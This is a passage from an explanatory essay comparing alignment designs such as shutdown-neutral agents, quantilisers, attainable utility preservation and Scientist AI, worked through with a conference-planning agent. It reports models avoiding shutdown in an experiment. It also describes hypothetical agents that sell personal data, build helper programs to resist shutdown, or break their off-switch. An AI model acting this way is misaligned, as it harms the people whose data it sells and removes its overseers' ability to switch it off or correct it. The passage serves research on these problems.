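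Thornley replies that the agent could instead use "resolute choice", making a plan and sticking to it. After giving up the splendid hall, the agent would refuse any later swap that left it with something worse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a rule of this kind, due to Petersen, that makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps.

Some philosophers think it irrational to let a present choice depend on options that are already gone. Thornley answers that someone building an agent needs to know only whether it can choose this way. That seems right, because the builder is concerned with how the agent behaves, not whether it meets a norm of rationality. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) identifies psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice. For a machine, the problem becomes whether training can produce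 an agent that chooses this way. Thornley adds that these agents' preferences are complete in ordinary use, when every plan leaves some chance of every length. The agents still violate another standard axiom, independence, which exposes them to different money pumps. Thornley accepts that this might lead them to change their preferences, but expects the change to be difficult and costly.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises the more practical objection that neutrality can reduce what an agent achieves. An agent on a grid might be able to collect one coin in two moves, or press a button that gives it three more moves and collect two coins. An ordinary agent presses the button. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time, so it averages 1.5 coins. If the longer run offered 100 coins, it would still press the button only half the time and average 50.5. The usefulness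 score doesn't capture this loss, because it compares an agent only with what was possible in the time it chose.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness. An agent that cared about collecting as many coins as possible would have a reason to prolong its own life, the incentive they are trying to avoid. The loss may be smaller in practice than in the grid, because the society can always decide to keep the agent running until September, though it can't expect the agent to arrange this itself.

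Thorstad also doubts that such a drastic measure is necessary. He discusses an experiment in which a shutdown would interrupt models during a list of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were instructed to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of it. But Thornley's design is a backup for agents that understand the instructions and don't care about them, and the experiment provides little evidence about such agents.

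Another drawback is recklessness. Suppose the agent can raise $1,000 honestly or $2,000 by selling the delegates' personal details. If it sells them, there is a 99% chance that the society will switch it off before it can raise a further $100,000, compared with 1% if it is honest. Honesty brings in $100,000 on average and selling the details brings in $3,000. But the agent sells them, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whether it stops early or late. An employee who was sure that nothing she did could affect her chances of being fired might behave similarly. Thornley answers that the society can switch the agent off and retrain it to care about privacy. Retraining would help next year's delegates, but not those whose details had already been sold.

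The agent may also arrange in advance to be hard to switch off. Suppose a speaker has a 50% chance of accepting an invitation. If she declines, the agent will run until September but raise nothing more. If she accepts, there is an 80% chance that staff will take over and switch the agent off in June, and a 20% chance that it will run until September and raise $3,000. The agent therefore raises an average of $500 in the cases where it runs until September. Now suppose it can build a second program that will resist shutdown if she accepts, raising its chance of running until September in that case to 80%. The September average rises to $1,333, and the average for the cases where it is switched off in June stays the same.

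The agent will therefore build the program if doing so takes few enough resources, even though the agent itself would not resist shutdown once it knew the speaker's answer. Thornley expects such arrangements to require a lot of resources and be easy to notice. It is still awkward that a design meant to remove a subgoal can let the agent pursue it through a helper.

### Settling for a good option

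An agent might be safer if it didn't try so hard to achieve its goal. A "quantiliser", proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as the plans human organisers tend to make, each weighted by how often they make it. It ranks these by how well they serve its goal, then chooses at random from the best fraction *q*, which is the top 1% if *q* is 0.01.

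Keeping only a fraction *q* of the range makes each remaining plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. If an action *a* has probability *P*(*a*) in the ordinary range, the quantiliser chooses it with a probability of at most

*P*(*a*)/*q*.

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of picking a plan at random from the ordinary range. If one in a million of the organisers' plans would lead to a disaster and *q* = 0.01, the chance of a disaster is at most one in 10,000. It would be that high only if every disastrous plan ranked in the top 1%, which could happen because a plan that ignores the fire regulations may look very efficient.

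*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely to be fine, while someone who searches the heap by a flawed standard might pick the rotten one. The quantiliser doesn't have to identify which plans are dangerous, but somebody has to supply a range of actions that is safe on the whole, and *Embedded Agency* asks where that range would come from.

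The guarantee also weakens if the agent makes a series of choices. If it quantilises ten decisions separately with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the ordinary range. The agent could avoid this by choosing a whole plan at the start, but as Soares argued about the biologist's experiments, nobody can write out a complete plan for a long and surprising project.

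The limit on a quantiliser's harm also limits its success. If only one ordinary plan in a million would solve an unusual problem, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 will find such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. Lowering *q* improves the odds of a solution but raises the limit on harm by the same factor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that making agents optimise less strongly is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts good planning as well as bad. It suggests that shortening the horizon, as MONA does, need not harm performance over short periods.

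It is also hard to decide how good is good enough. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the idea to agents whose rewards may be misleading. The designer has to give the agent a threshold, and the paper leaves open how an agent could set its own.

Quantilisers keep whatever subgoals are common in the ordinary range. If most organisers build up a cash reserve, the agent will probably do so too. It inherits their planning and may do none of its own beyond what ranking the plans requires. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers among the agents that tend to seek power. For example, if the ordinary range for the robot in the corridor gives equal weight to being off and to each of the three rooms, the robot will stay on three times out of four, averaged over all its possible goals, which is as often as a perfect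 maximiser would.

### Leaving other possibilities alone

Attainable utility preservation lets an agent try as hard as it likes but charges it for changing what it could do. The designer chooses some other goals, called auxiliary goals, that the agent isn't actually pursuing. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of them if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the method, in which the agent maximises

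*R* − λ · (total change in the auxiliary values)/(total of those values if it does nothing).

*R* is the ordinary reward for the action, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the conference agent has two auxiliary goals, putting on a concert and buying a boat, and that after doing nothing it could still achieve a value of 10 on each. Booking one hall would change these values to 11 and 9, a total change of 2. Reserving every hall in the city would change them to 22 and 4, a total change of 18. For the conference, one hall is worth 5 and every hall is worth 6, because a spare might be useful.

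| λ | Score for one hall | Score for every hall | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | reserves every hall |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4.2 | books one hall |
| 60 | −1 | −48 | nothing, which scores 0 |

The penalty covers gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, so it applies directly to convergent subgoals. Suppose staff will switch the agent off tonight unless it breaks the switch. Breaking the switch would greatly increase what the agent could do tomorrow, so the penalty would be large. If the penalty covered only losses, the agent could break the switch without being penalized.

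*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) justifies the method on the grounds that designers will probably describe the goal wrongly at first. An agent that keeps many goals achievable will usually keep the right one achievable too, so its designers can correct their mistake. Wentworth and Lorell had a similar hope for an AI that protects whatever is useful for most plans. The auxiliary goals don't have to be carefully chosen. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), used random ones in grid tests. The agents in the 2019 paper acted cautiously and still did their jobs, but they were tested in grids, which offer very few ways to gain power.

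As the table suggests, a lot depends on λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ as results come in, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee would suit an agent that organises hundreds of small events. It is less reassuring if a single bad outcome could be irreversible, because even a very low rate, such as one in ten thousand events, allows for a disaster.

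The method doesn't reduce planning. To work out the penalty, the agent has to consider how it would put on a concert or buy a boat, so it does means-end reasoning even for ends it doesn't have. It then gives up some of the benefits of this reasoning, because the method penalizes learning a new skill, saving money and making useful contacts, all of which increase what the agent can do. The penalty also measures only the agent's own abilities, so the designers would have to extend it to cover the agent giving a second program control of every hall.

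### Predicting without acting

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) building a system that doesn't pursue goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than a single confident answer. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

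A conference organiser could ask Scientist AI how many people would come if the event were in June rather than July, or how likely the caterer was to go bankrupt, but it would not book anything. Bengio and colleagues propose three main uses for it: speeding up scientific research, checking the actions of other AI agents, and helping people build more capable AI safely. As a check, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and people could have the action blocked if the estimate was too high.

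A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. If a society announces a prediction that only 90 people will come to its event, others may stay home and make the prediction come true. Rewarding the system for accuracy in such cases could teach it to give answers that make themselves true, which would be a kind of action. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. They also suggest limiting the system to counterfactual questions, such as how many people would come if nobody heard the prediction.

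Even if this works, somebody has to use the answers. Suppose the organiser writes a short program that drafts a thousand emails every hour, asks the Scientist AI how many tickets each would sell, and sends the best one. Together, the two programs are planning, because they choose actions by comparing predicted consequences. The Scientist AI still has no subgoals, but it supplies the world model for a combined system that may have many. The same thing happens more slowly if the organiser reads the predictions and sends the emails herself.

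This objection shows that a safe predictor can still be used unsafely. It is weaker against the predictor itself. When the organiser does the planning, she already has the ordinary human reasons not to sell the delegates' details, and nothing in the Scientist AI resists being switched off. But keeping her involved is slow, and as Gwern argued about passive tools, people will be tempted to remove her from the process.

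The Scientist AI may also need to understand planning extremely well. It can't predict what a rival organiser will do without working out what she wants and how she might get it. Modelling her goals is different from adopting them, but it means the system already has the knowledge an agent would need. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and strategies to reduce the risk that agency will emerge in the system, but it is not yet known whether they will work on a very capable model.

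### A conference at sea

Now suppose the society decides to hold the conference on a ferry at sea. Nobody on its staff has tried this, and it takes a year to arrange. Ten days before the ferry is due to sail, its engine fails. The best solution, though odd, is to have a tug tow the ferry to the city aquarium's pier and hold the conference on board there.

| Design | What it would probably do | What could go wrong |
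|---|---|---|
| MONA | Suggest the tow, if training has taught it that organisers approve of ideas like this | The organiser misses the point of a good idea, or the agent talks her into a bad one |
| No preference about length | Work out the tow and arrange it | It cuts a legal corner that gets it switched off before the conference |
| Quantiliser | Move to a hotel or cancel, as most organisers would | It almost never finds the tow |
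| Attainable utility preservation | Hire one tug, with no spare tug and little extra cash | The tug is late and the agent has nothing in reserve |
| Scientist AI | Estimate the chance that the tow would work | Nobody thinks of asking |

The agent with no preference about length keeps the most ability on a task like this, because its design removes only one subgoal. It also leaves the most for people to worry about, since the agent can still hoard money or deceive the aquarium. Attainable utility preservation restricts hoarding directly, but it makes the agent less prepared for surprises, and a year-long project will have many. MONA limits the agent's originality to what its overseer can appreciate. This may matter less than it seems, because most people can understand why a tow is useful once somebody explains it.

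The quantiliser gives up the most, because its mathematical limit on harm depends on staying close to what organisers usually do, and they don't usually have to run a conference on a broken ferry. The Scientist AI might understand the situation better than any of the others, but someone else would still have to act, for example by calling the tug company.

The society could combine several of these designs. It might train an agent with MONA, give it no preference about when it is shut down, penalize it for gaining power, and have a Scientist AI check its actions. Such an agent would ask permission for the tow, hire only one tug, and let someone switch it off halfway across the harbour. If someone did, the society would need a person who knew how to finish the job.
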